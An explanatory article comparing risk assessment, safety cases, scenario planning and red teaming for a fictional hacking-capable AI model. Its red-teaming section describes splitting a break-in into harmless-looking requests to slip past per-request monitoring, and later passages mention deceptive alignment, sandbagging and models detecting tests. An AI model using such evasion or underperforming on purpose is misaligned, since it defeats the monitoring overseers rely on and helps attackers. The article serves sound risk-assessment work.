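# Using probabilistic risk assessment together with safety cases, scenario planning and red teaming for advanced AI

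## The four methods and what each produces

Probabilistic risk assessment, safety cases, scenario planning and red teaming are four methods for judging how dangerous a technology is. Researchers, companies and government institutes now use them, or propose to use them, on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list the ways harm could occur and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In scenario planning, people describe several contrasting futures to prepare for them, usually without giving them probabilities. In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and look for failures.

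The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped guide, lists all four methods among the practices for managing AI risk. It classifies scenario planning as a way to identify risks, and the other three as ways to work out how large a risk is and whether it is acceptable.

The differences are easiest to see when all four methods are applied to one decision. Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Security teams would pay for it, and criminals might use it to break into company networks. The developer must decide whether to release the model to the public through its own servers, where staff can monitor and close accounts. It cares most about the first year. The developer, the model and all the numbers in this example are fictional.

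### Probabilistic risk assessment

Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers for one scenario form a triplet (s, p, x), where s describes the scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which first developed PRAs of nuclear power plants in the 1970s, still starts from much the same questions, according to its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024).

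To answer the first question, analysts draw diagrams. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the main kinds and gives an AI example of each. An event tree starts from a cause and branches wherever events can go more than one way. The developer's tree starts with the model's release. The first branch is whether the model has the skill to guide an amateur through a break-in. Tests so far are mixed, so the developer gives this a probability of 0.5. If the model has the skill, the developer puts the probability that criminals use it against companies within the year at 0.1. If they do, it puts the probability that the attack shuts a company down for a week at 0.02.

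The probability of the whole path is a product. Touzet and colleagues quote the formula from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, where the upright bar means "given that":

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

= 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001

So the chance of a week-long shutdown by this route in the first year is one in a thousand. Each factor is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. For example, 0.1 is the chance that criminals misuse the model if it has the skill, so the chance of both is 0.05. The tree has four endings, whose probabilities add up to 1: the model lacks the skill (0.5), it has the skill but isn't misused (0.45), it is misused without causing the shutdown (0.049), and the misuse causes the shutdown (0.001).

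A fault tree works backwards from the harm to its causes, and joins the causes with AND and OR gates. The event tree's last factor, 0.02, can be calculated this way. For a shutdown, criminals must get into the network AND the developer's monitoring must fail to close their account in time. They get in if the model writes a deceptive email that wins them a password (0.06) OR finds an unpatched flaw in the company's software (0.04). The developer treats these as alternatives that never occur together, so it adds them and gets 0.1. If monitoring fails one time in five, whichever way the criminals got in, the result is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Touzet and colleagues describe it as typical to use an event tree for the sequence of events and fault trees for the chance that the safety systems in that sequence fail.

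The fault tree also shows the developer where to act. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the harm. There are two here: a successful email plus failed monitoring, and a software flaw plus failed monitoring. Because failed monitoring is in both, halving its rate halves the risk of the whole pathway, from 0.001 to 0.0005. Halving the emails' success rate only reduces the risk to 0.0007.

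One pathway is one triplet. A fuller list for the developer might look like this, with the scenarios in order of damage:

| Scenario | Probability in the first year | Damage | Probability of at least this much damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of one company's customer records | 0.01 | $2 million | 0.0111 |
| Week-long shutdown of one company | 0.001 | $50 million | 0.0011 |
| Shutdown of many companies through a shared supplier | 0.0001 | $2 billion | 0.0001 |

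Plotting the last column against the damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. They prefer "probability *and* consequence" to the common formula "probability times consequence", because multiplying the two hides how large a rare loss could be. In the table, multiplying each row's probability by its damage and adding the results gives an expected loss of $270,000, which any sizeable firm could set aside. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the bottom row, where the actual loss would be $2 billion, more than any firm would set aside. Kaplan and Garrick also add a final category, "other", for scenarios nobody has thought of, so that analysts have to consider what probability to give it.

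Single values make the result look more certain than it is. Suppose the developer admits that the capability factor could lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the misuse factor from 0.03 to 0.3 and the harm factor from 0.005 to 0.08. The product then ranges from 0.00003 to about 0.02, a factor of more than 600. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to show how often the product falls in each part of that span. The NRC therefore describes the result of a PRA as a spectrum of outcomes, each with its own distribution of frequencies. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors choose broad bands of likelihood and severity because AI has too little failure history to support exact figures.

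A probabilistic risk assessment gives decision-makers a list of pathways to harm, with a range of likelihoods and damages for each, and indicates which safeguard would lower the total risk most.

### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

AI developers already publish numbers about dangerous skills from capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Suppose the fictional model solves 70% of a standard set of hacking exercises. That score is evidence about the chance that the model can take an amateur through a real break-in, which the event tree put at 0.5. But the share of exercises solved is not the same quantity as that chance, so 0.7 should not simply replace 0.5. Nor does the score measure overall danger, because it is almost no evidence about the two factors that follow in the tree.

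If the developer releases the model only to security firms whose identity it has checked, the estimate for misuse might drop from 0.1 to 0.01. The estimate for the whole pathway would then fall tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.0001, even though the model still solves 70% of the exercises.

Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the same distinction with the ocean, which is a hazard, or source of danger. The risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on a liner. A dangerous capability is a hazard in this sense. Touzet and colleagues call capability scores inputs to a risk model and complain that most public attempts to estimate AI risk stop at those scores and leave out the attackers' behaviour, the choice of target and the path to the harm. They add that a benchmark measures even capability imperfectly, because one score probably reflects several skills.

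### Safety case

A developer making a safety case starts from the conclusion it hopes to defend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, under which the argument must show that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". A case for release to vetted security firms therefore doesn't cover release to the public.

Touzet and colleagues say a safety case usually consists of claims, arguments and evidence, along with defeaters, which are conditions under which the argument would fail. The developer's top claim might be that releasing the model through its own servers, with identity checks and monitoring, does not noticeably raise the number of successful break-ins at companies. The developer then splits this into smaller claims, including that the model gives amateurs no useful help.

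The developer can't test a claim about all future criminals, so it replaces that claim with one it can test, which Touzet and colleagues call substitution. The new claim is that amateurs with the model do no better on a practice network built like a real company's than amateurs with a search engine. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's uplift, or how much using the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

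The evidence is a trial with 40 volunteers, half of whom had access to the model. One volunteer in each group of 20 reached the practice network's customer database. The argument is the reasoning that connects this result to the claim. The practice network had weaker defences than most companies have, and the volunteers had more time than an intruder could count on, so the model's help, which made no difference in the trial, should make none in a real attack.

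Now a defeater. Criminals might connect the model to attack software that the volunteers did not have. If they do, the trial result is still true and no longer supports the claim. The developer can repeat the trial with such software or narrow the claim. (The same doubt is a good reason for the 0.5 in the event tree.)

AISI expects safety cases for AI to combine experiments, conceptual and mathematical arguments, facts about the deployment and the company's organisation, and failed attempts to break the safeguards. For models that lack a dangerous skill altogether, AISI considers arguments from capability evaluations enough. Once a model has the skill, the argument has to rest on something else, such as safeguards.

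The decision-maker receives a document whose conclusion is "safe enough to release, under these conditions", with the reasons laid out so that a critic can challenge a particular step. It doesn't have to include a probability. Touzet and colleagues explain that people building a safety case look for the minimum set of evidence that credibly supports the claim, rather than cataloguing the ways harm could happen, as they would for a risk model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both referred to safety cases in their policies for highly capable models.

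### Scenario planning

In scenario planning, the developer considers different ways the world around the release could change, which the previous two methods treat as more or less fixed. For example, the developer might write three versions of the next two years.

In one scenario, companies benefit more from the model than criminals do. Their security teams run it on their own software and fix the flaws it finds, which removes the easy targets. In another, a rival publishes an equally capable model four months after the release, and anyone can download it. Identity checks and account monitoring then no longer protect anyone, because criminals have no reason to open an account. In the last, outside programmers build tools that let the model run a break-in from start to finish. The price of computing time then limits attacks, rather than the supply of skilled people.

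The developer asks what it would wish it had done in each of these futures and what it would notice first, rather than which is most likely. Giving security teams access a few weeks before everyone else helps in all three. Spending the whole safety budget on account monitoring looks sensible in the first but wasteful in the second. The output is a short set of futures, the preparations that are useful in all of them, and some early signs to watch for, such as the capability of the best downloadable models.

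Bengio and colleagues do something similar for policymakers, describing three paths they consider plausible for AI progress up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, continue at its present pace, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

The word "scenario" has different meanings in PRA and scenario planning. In risk modelling, scenario building means mapping the steps from one hazard to one harm, such as the path from release to misuse to shutdown, so that analysts can assign each step a probability. Scenario planning examines the wider conditions that affect all such paths. If the rival's model appears, the misuse factor changes in every row of the developer's table. Writers on AI risk don't always distinguish the two terms. For example, Touzet and colleagues cite a research programme that Convergence Analysis calls "scenario planning" as an example of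 work on scenario building.

### Red teaming

In red teaming, the developer hires people to attack the model before criminals can. Bengio and colleagues describe a red team as a group that searches for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Its members may specialize in one field, in this case network intrusion, or explore without a fixed target. Unlike a benchmark, which uses the same questions for every model, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing and follow up on anything that looks weak. Much of the work is trying "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions.

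Say the team works for three weeks and writes up two results. In the first, a tester split a break-in into twelve requests that each looked like routine work for a network administrator. The model wrote working code for all twelve, and the monitoring raised no alarm. The approach worked in seven of ten tries. The report on this finding gives the exact requests so that the developer's engineers can reproduce the failure and fix it.

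The second is a failed attempt. Two testers spent 60 hours trying to get the model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They used role-play, rare languages and requests hidden in long documents, but every time the model refused or its filters blocked the attempt.

One successful red-team attempt proves that a failure is possible, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret because its value depends on who tried, for how long and with what access. AISI accepts failed attempts as evidence for a safety case only if they come with a positive argument that the search was reliable, for example that the team was skilled and had a strong incentive to succeed. The 60 hours and the list of techniques are therefore as important to report as the finding.

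Placed next to each other, the outputs for the release decision are:

| Method | Question it answers | What the decision-maker receives | Who uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | What can go wrong, how likely is it and how bad would it be? | Pathways with ranges of probability and damage, and the steps where a safeguard helps most | Nuclear regulators and plant operators; Wisakanto and colleagues offer a version for AI developers, evaluators and regulators |
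| Safety case | Why should anyone believe that this system is safe enough for this use in this setting? | A claim with its argument, evidence and defeaters | Defence bodies; AI developers in their safety policies; AISI in its research |
| Scenario planning | What different futures should the developer be ready for? | A few contrasting futures, preparations that suit several of them, and early signs | Researchers and policymakers who study the effects of AI |
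| Red teaming | How can an adversary make this system fail? | Reproducible failures, and a record of the attacks that did not work | AI companies and outside testers |

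## What each method misses and which other method can supply it

### Risk assessment and safety cases

Touzet and colleagues think many people in AI safety mistakenly equate writing a safety case with mapping the ways a system could cause harm. A safety case needs only enough evidence to support its claim, so even a flawless one may leave many routes to harm unexplored.

The fictional developer's safety case has this problem. Its top claim was that the release would not noticeably raise the number of successful break-ins at companies. An attack on a shared supplier counts as one break-in, even if it shuts down dozens of companies, yet such attacks made up $200,000 of the $270,000 expected loss in the risk table. The developer could therefore prove its claim without reducing most of the expected loss. The volunteer trial also has a gap, since it only involved amateurs and gives no information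 about skilled criminals who might use the model to work faster.

Substitution, which replaces an untestable claim with a testable one, makes this worse. Touzet and colleagues point out that it introduces an approximation, and that nobody can then recover a faithful path to harm from the finished argument. The limits of the test also limit the new claim. In the trial, one volunteer in each group of 20 succeeded. Even if the model had tripled an amateur's chance of success, from 5% to 15%, a group of 20 using it would have at most one success about 18% of the time.

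Touzet and colleagues therefore want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases. If a developer claims that it has identified, estimated and mitigated all the key hazards, the pathways and probabilities in its risk model are evidence that it has identified and estimated them. It needs other evidence, such as tests of its monitoring, to show that it has mitigated them.

A safety case can fill gaps in the risk assessment. The figure of 0.001 holds for a release through the developer's own servers, with monitoring, in the first year. People who copy the number onto a slide tend to leave out those conditions. In a safety case, the developer has to write down the setting, the assumptions and the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.

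The developer also has to justify its claim that the risk is low enough. An event tree can't show whether a one in a thousand chance, for example, is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a principle in British safety regulation called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under it, an organisation may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. To show that it has reached that point, the developer has to make an argument comparing the safeguards it adopted with those it rejected.

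The contrast is partly one of degree. Wisakanto and colleagues make assessors record their assumptions and reasons next to each estimate, so a good PRA includes some context. But a developer can also argue about harms that can't be reliably estimated. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of discrimination, which even rough scales capture poorly, and loss of control over an AI system, for which there is no relevant history.

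Wisakanto and colleagues warn that developers may write a safety case for a narrower setting than the one in which people will use the system, because a narrow setting is easier to argue about, and so leave out the risks beyond it. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose building the case around the whole system, which should make those risks harder to leave out.

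The other complaint is that one failed claim can invalidate the entire argument. If the developer's defeater about attack software turns out to be true, the developer has no case until it finds new evidence. In the event tree, the developer would still have an estimate, but a higher one: raising the capability factor from 0.5 to perhaps 0.8 would increase the total from 0.001 to 0.0016. Touzet and colleagues similarly say that risk models benefit from certainty but don't need it.

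### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and she argues that people who set out to make such a case will tend to succeed.

Touzet and colleagues take two criticisms of safety cases from her paper. The first is "argumentative closure", in which a logically convincing case for safety hides a range of plausible failures that nobody has examined, because people stop looking once the argument seems finished. The second is confirmation bias, in which the people writing the case notice and use the evidence that supports safety and unconsciously disregard the rest. For example, the developer's staff got the result they hoped for, one success in each group, and wrote it up. If five volunteers with the model had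 reached the customer database and only one without it, the staff would probably have checked the practice network for faults and run the trial again.

Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement" and says it drew particular attention to her paper. Higher accident rates alone aren't strong evidence against safety cases, since offshore drilling is dangerous for many reasons unrelated to them.

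Other safety engineers accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject objections that assume engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), a good safety case must also consider why the system may be unsafe. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research showing that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

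The usual remedies are defeaters and independent challenge. Writing defeaters helps because it forces people to think about how each claim could be false. However, the people who wrote the claim generally write its defeaters too, so they can miss the same possibilities in both. The fictional developer, for example, thought of attack software but not of skilled criminals.

An outside critic might have done so, if the critic was independent of the developer. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results. They list proposals for changing this, including pooled funding, a regulator's list of auditors who rotate between companies, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

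Leveson would change the task so that people try to show that the system is unsafe. Touzet and colleagues observe that this would make the work much more like mapping pathways for a risk model. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) adds that confirmation bias doesn't arise when a regulator requires a specific process, because the company no longer chooses which information to provide.

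That remedy works only if somebody has already decided what to require. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Until such standards exist, somebody still has to choose the tests, and the bias can enter through that choice.

Another proposal is for reviewers to read a "risk case", which sets out the dangers, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This is a fair warning about borrowing terms carelessly, but it is weak evidence that a second, adversarial document would fail for AI.

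### Risk assessment and red teaming

The fictional red team's trick of splitting a break-in into harmless-looking requests worked in seven of ten tries. Its report doesn't show how much this matters, because the testers measured how often the trick works, not how often criminals would use it.

The fault tree had the monitoring failing one time in five. If seven in ten is its failure rate against split requests, the developer can work out the effect for different shares of criminals who use the trick:

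| Share of criminals who split their requests | Chance that monitoring fails | Chance of a week-long shutdown in the first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | 0.00100 |
| One in ten | 0.25 | 0.00125 |
| Half | 0.45 | 0.00225 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.00350 |

The same finding could raise the risk by a quarter, or it could more than triple it. To choose a row, the developer needs evidence about criminals, such as whether they are already sharing the trick on their forums.

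A finding can also matter at more than one step. Ziosi and colleagues sketch a pathway in which criminals use AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose deceptive messages for a ransomware attack. Because AI reduces the time and expertise needed at each step, it can increase both the number of attacks and their success rate. The twelve pieces of working code may therefore be a reason to raise the developer's misuse factor of 0.1 too.

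The red team also improved the risk model in a way that the people who built it probably could not have. The model showed failed monitoring as a single box with a single rate. The red team found one cause of that failure, which is that the monitor judges requests one at a time. Because failed monitoring is in both minimal cut sets, using this weakness helps both criminals who steal a password and criminals who exploit a software flaw. Red teams are good at finding such routes because they aren't limited to the failures already in the diagram.

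The failed ransomware attempts are harder to use, because testing sets only a lower bound on a model's capability. Wisakanto and colleagues think that testers will usually fail to bring out everything a model can do, and often can't tell whether they have missed something. Ziosi and colleagues explain that testers may have less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users. More capable models may also detect that they are being tested and adapt, which Wisakanto and colleagues expect to make red teaming less effective over time. So 60 hours of failed attempts may justify lowering the estimated probability for ransomware, but not setting it to zero.

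Wisakanto and colleagues take part of this criticism from Feffer and colleagues (2024), whom they cite for the complaint that red teaming had no quantitative measure of risk and no systematic coverage of possible threats. Their complaint describes practice from more than two years ago. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reported that external evaluations had become more common, though there was still little consensus on how to run them, what they should cover, and how developers should disclose and act on the results.

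Ziosi and colleagues treat testers' limited access to models as a central difficulty. They cite studies suggesting that testers who see only a model's outputs miss risks. Access to training data, deployment information or the model's internal workings would help, but developers worry that it would expose secrets. So a failed attack through an ordinary account is weaker evidence of safety than a failed attack by a team that could look inside the model.

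Testers can use the safety case to decide where to spend their time. One false claim may be enough to defeat the argument, so the fictional red team should connect the model to attack software before spending another week on role-play. If the attack works, the defeater is true, and the developer learns this before criminals do. This is close to what Leveson asks for, because the testers succeed by showing that the system is unsafe.

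### Risk assessment and scenario planning

A risk model contains only the pathways its modelers thought of, plus whatever probability they assign to "other", and their sources for those pathways are limited. Ziosi and colleagues warn that AI incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attracted attention, and that they can't include harms that haven't happened yet. Published lists of AI risks help people notice things they would otherwise forget, but Ziosi and colleagues, citing Koessler and Schuett, caution that such lists can seem complete when they aren't.

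Scenario planning can widen the list because it starts from changes in the world. Suppose the rival in the developer's second scenario releases its downloadable model, and four in five criminals switch to it. The misuse factor for the developer's own model falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and the calculated chance of a shutdown by this route falls fivefold, from 0.001 to 0.0002. But companies face more danger than before, because nobody is monitoring the criminals who switched. The scenario shows that the calculation, though correct, covers only harm that passes through the developer's own servers.

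The developer can also use scenarios to check the "other" category. If an afternoon's discussion of three futures produces several serious pathways that the table lacked, the table was probably far from complete, and the developer should increase the allowance for "other". Scenarios don't help with harms that nobody in the room can imagine, and for those Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample margin in the assessed risk.

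Scenario planning doesn't rank risks. The third scenario, in which outside programmers automate break-ins from start to finish, suggests a new pathway where one gang robs hundreds of small firms in a night. However vivid it is, the scenario doesn't show whether the developer should spend its next $100,000 on preventing that or on protecting shared suppliers. Touzet and colleagues say that the scenarios inside a risk model can't support real trade-offs without estimates, and the same is true of scenario planning. Ziosi and colleagues mention British government scenario exercises whose outcomes range from the gradual effects of AI adoption to global catastrophe, but that range alone isn't enough to set a budget.

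Developers tend to assess a model early, but many harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products. The scenarios in an early assessment are therefore mostly guesswork, and assigning probabilities to them doesn't make them more reliable. The developer will have to revisit both the scenarios and the estimates once it can see how people use the model.

### Starting the safety case from hazards

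Feakins and colleagues come from safety engineering, and they think researchers on frontier AI have borrowed the safety case without the work that should come before it. In established practice, engineers first define the system and its setting and identify the hazards. They then assess each risk, try to eliminate or reduce it, and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. They use the safety argument to explain and justify those steps, and they keep developing it from the start of the design until the system goes out of use.

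Many safety cases for AI start only once the developer has a finished model, which it tests for dangerous capabilities before arguing from the results that release is safe. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation. An aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights without crashes are only part of the argument. By this standard, the fictional developer should have started before training. For example, it should have considered whether to leave working attack code out of the training data, since a volunteer trial could not make up for skipping that step.

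They also criticise individual safety cases, including a published template for arguing that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks. The fictional developer makes much the same argument. The template links evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient.

Feakins and colleagues are also concerned about how hazards are chosen. One influential framework defines a harm as catastrophic if it involves billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with a wrongly specified goal becomes hazardous only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who decides. A hazard analysis makes someone write down an answer, though it doesn't settle the question.

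The case study illustrates the proposed alternative. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and every branch ends in evidence.

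In the weapons example, the capability comes from information in the training data, which is too vast for developers to remove everything relevant. Training on human feedback reduces harmful answers but doesn't eliminate them. The developer then adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it responds. Some risk remains, and training on human feedback may also have made the model more inclined to flatter its users. A named person, the "risk owner", decides whether to accept the remaining risks.

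The case study is an illustration that covers two of many possible hazards and takes its evidence from published research on various systems, so it doesn't establish that any particular model is safe. It gives no probabilities for the two events. Its top goal is still a positive claim about safety, so Leveson's worry about confirmation bias applies to it too.

The general recommendation is still persuasive, partly because it addresses another critic's objection. Feakins and colleagues discuss AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a safety case is supposed to involve gathering evidence about risk throughout development. If they are right, much of the dispute is about how AI developers have used safety cases so far.

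### Safety cases that change after release

An argument that was sound at release may not stay sound. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a "dynamic safety case management system". In a dynamic safety case, the developer links claims to indicators, which are measurements with thresholds set in advance. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer has to reopen the part of the argument that depends on it. Touzet and colleagues draw on this proposal and would like a similar system for risk models.

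To test the claim that monitoring stops most criminals in time, staff at the fictional developer could open 20 accounts every month, imitate an attack from each and count how many attacks the monitoring misses. The risk model is based on four misses in 20, and the developer sets the threshold for action at six. One month, the count is seven. If seven in 20 is the true failure rate, the chance of a shutdown by this route is 0.00175 rather than 0.001. The developer must now repair the monitoring, restrict access or explain why the release is still acceptable.

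Scenario planning can supply indicators for a dynamic safety case. The developer had already identified the capability of the best downloadable models as an early sign of its second scenario. Somebody would have to remember to check that sign if it were only listed in a static document. In a dynamic safety case, the developer could attach it to the claim that identity checks protect companies, and require staff to review the claim when a downloadable model solves 60% of the hacking exercises.

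Indicators, like the pathways in a risk model, cover only what somebody thought to include. Touzet and colleagues also warn that risk modelling may get harder as AI improves, because models might deliberately underperform in tests (sandbagging) and existing benchmarks may miss new capabilities. Either problem could keep an indicator below its threshold while the danger grows. A threshold also protects people only if whoever sees it crossed has the authority to restrict the model.

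### Shared blind spots

The main objection to combining methods is that they may all be wrong for the same reason. The fictional developer's event tree begins with a release through the developer's own servers, and its safety case covers only that release. The red team attacked through ordinary accounts. The scenarios include a downloadable model, but it belongs to a rival. Nobody considered that a thief might copy the developer's own model and run it elsewhere, without monitoring or identity checks. All four documents would miss this risk even if they were careful and consistent with one another.

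Tests can create the same problem. If neither the hacking exercises nor the volunteer trial included attack software, the capability estimate and the safety argument are both too optimistic, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The problem also arises if the developer asks the same few security experts to estimate the probabilities, design the trial, brief the red team and write the scenarios. Anything those experts overlook will be missing from all four, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent opinions.

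Wisakanto and colleagues describe a deeper version of this, "common myopia". They argue that many ways of assessing AI risk assume that harms are uncommon, take obvious forms and can be patched once developers see them. These assumptions come from older, well-bounded technology. At least one of them fails if an intruder quietly copies a company's designs for a year. A developer that judges its safeguards by the number of break-ins companies report may never learn of such a theft.

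More documents may also reassure people more than they inform them. Feakins and colleagues use the phrase "paper safety", taken from the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006, for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Adding a risk table, a red-team report and a set of scenarios to such a safety case would not make anyone more likely to act on it. People can fail to act even on real warnings. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that in a surprisingly large number of accidents, people had detected the unsafe conditions before the loss.

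Using a separate team for each method can also create blind spots, according to Wisakanto and colleagues, because some risks only become visible when someone combines the evidence. A sensible compromise is for the teams to work independently, record their conclusions and only then compare them. The teams should also use different experts and tests, and include at least one group that the developer neither chose nor pays. This may be hard to arrange for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues report that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous external evaluations, so the people a developer asks for a second opinion may have contributed to the first.

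## Turning imagined scenarios into probabilities

The fictional developer had no estimate for the theft of its own model because nobody there had thought of it. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category leaves room for such events, but its probability is hard to choose when nobody knows what is in it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, regard this as the central limitation of current AI risk analysis. They contrast AI with medicine, where a regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and roughly how harmful it is. The regulator mainly has to find out how often the drug causes it. Advanced AI might cause kinds of damage that nobody has described, and someone has to describe them before anyone can assign them probabilities.

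Historical records can make this worse if analysts assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and colleagues call this assumption the Lucretius problem, a name they take from the writer Nassim Taleb.

### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events by what people know about them. Some have already happened. People have imagined others but never seen them, like the attack through a shared supplier in the fictional developer's table. Nobody has imagined the rest, which they label *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". Given enough time, all of these events would happen, but society would learn about each one only by suffering it. "Dark speculation" is a procedure for imagining them before they happen.

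In each round, staff at an agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, write one detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose ordinary job is to price risks, estimates how likely the story is over a given period and how much it would cost. The underwriters also follow real events and revise their estimates in response. The agency then combines the estimates into summary figures for decision-makers, publishes them with the story, and starts on another.

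The story has to specify who does what, in what order and in what setting. Ideally it also includes a point at which a different action would have prevented the loss. Suppose the developer's writers imagine that on a Friday in March a gang buys a contractor's password, logs in to the developer's storage, copies the model over the weekend and sells it. The underwriters can now ask how many contractors have access and how often gangs obtain such passwords. The developer also notices that a limit on weekend downloads would have stopped the theft, and it can add one whatever the probability.

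The paper keeps writers and underwriters apart because imagining an event in detail can raise people's estimates of its likelihood, as psychologists have found in experiments. Underwriters who had no part in the writing are freer to read an alarming story sceptically and give it a very low probability.

### The loss model

To work out what speculation adds, Carpenter and colleagues borrow a simple model from insurance:

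X(t) = Σ Zᵢ, added up from i = 1 to i = N(t)

Here t is the length of the period, N(t) is the number of catastrophes in it, Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th catastrophe, and X(t) is the total loss. If two catastrophes in ten years cost $50 million and $2 million, then N(10) is 2 and X(10) is $52 million. Catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, λ per year, and one arrival makes the next neither more nor less likely. Each loss is an independent draw from the same distribution, with an average of ξ. The expected loss over the period is therefore λ × ξ × t. (The full model adds a steady trend and small random fluctuations, which speculation doesn't affect.)

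An analyst with T years of records estimates the rate as N(T)/T and the average loss as the mean of the recorded losses. This breaks down for anything that has never happened, because N(T) is then zero and so is the estimated rate. The paper's "process-knowable risk estimate" adds a term for imagined events, with the underwriters' figures in place of records:

expected yearly loss = λ(observed) × ξ(observed) + λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined)

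The paper then compares this with the estimate of someone who relies on history and doesn't speculate systematically. That person may still notice imagined risks, with probability π, so their estimate is lower on average by (1 − π) × λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined).

Suppose the theft of customer records is the only event in the fictional developer's table that has happened before. It contributes $20,000 to the expected yearly loss, and the two imagined events contribute $250,000. With π at 0.2, the history-based estimate is $20,000 + 0.2 × $250,000 = $70,000, which is $200,000 less than the full estimate of $270,000.

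This looks like a strong result, but the paper measures the shortfall against its own estimate and not against the truth. It assumes that the person relying on history can't estimate the imagined losses better than the underwriters can. Suppose attacks through shared suppliers are really ten times rarer than the underwriters think:

| | True expected loss | Estimate with scenarios | Estimate from history |
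| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underwriters are right | $270,000 | $270,000 | $70,000 |
| Supplier attacks are ten times rarer | $90,000 | $270,000 | $70,000 |

In the second row, the person who didn't speculate is much closer. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss figures but assume that they average out to zero, so the errors make the estimate less certain without pushing it up or down. They deal separately with exaggeration, which they call "hyperanxiety". One inflated story could push the total past the level at which a regulator would delay or ban a technology, most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other stories to dilute it. Their remedy is for underwriters to become more sceptical as stories become more extreme. The model assumes that underwriters would do this, but whether real ones would is an empirical question.

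The authors acknowledge that some other assumptions are doubtful. Attacks often cluster after someone discovers a new exploit, and damage to a power grid spreads to transport and finance. The authors think a more elaborate model could handle both. A harder problem is that an AI system with harmful aims might choose the actions that people have not imagined and prepared for. For this reason, the authors suggest keeping some stories secret, which conflicts with their plan to publish them.

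They also claim that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. That seems right for finding safeguards, such as the limit on downloads, but it's right for estimating risk only if the underwriters' prices are reasonably good.

### The terrorism insurance data call

The US government already does something similar for terrorism. Insurers there must offer cover against terrorist attacks, with a federal backstop for their losses, and must report to the government every year. According to the U.S. Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), each year's call includes a new modelled loss scenario. Larger insurers must answer questions about it, which are left out of the worksheet for small insurers.

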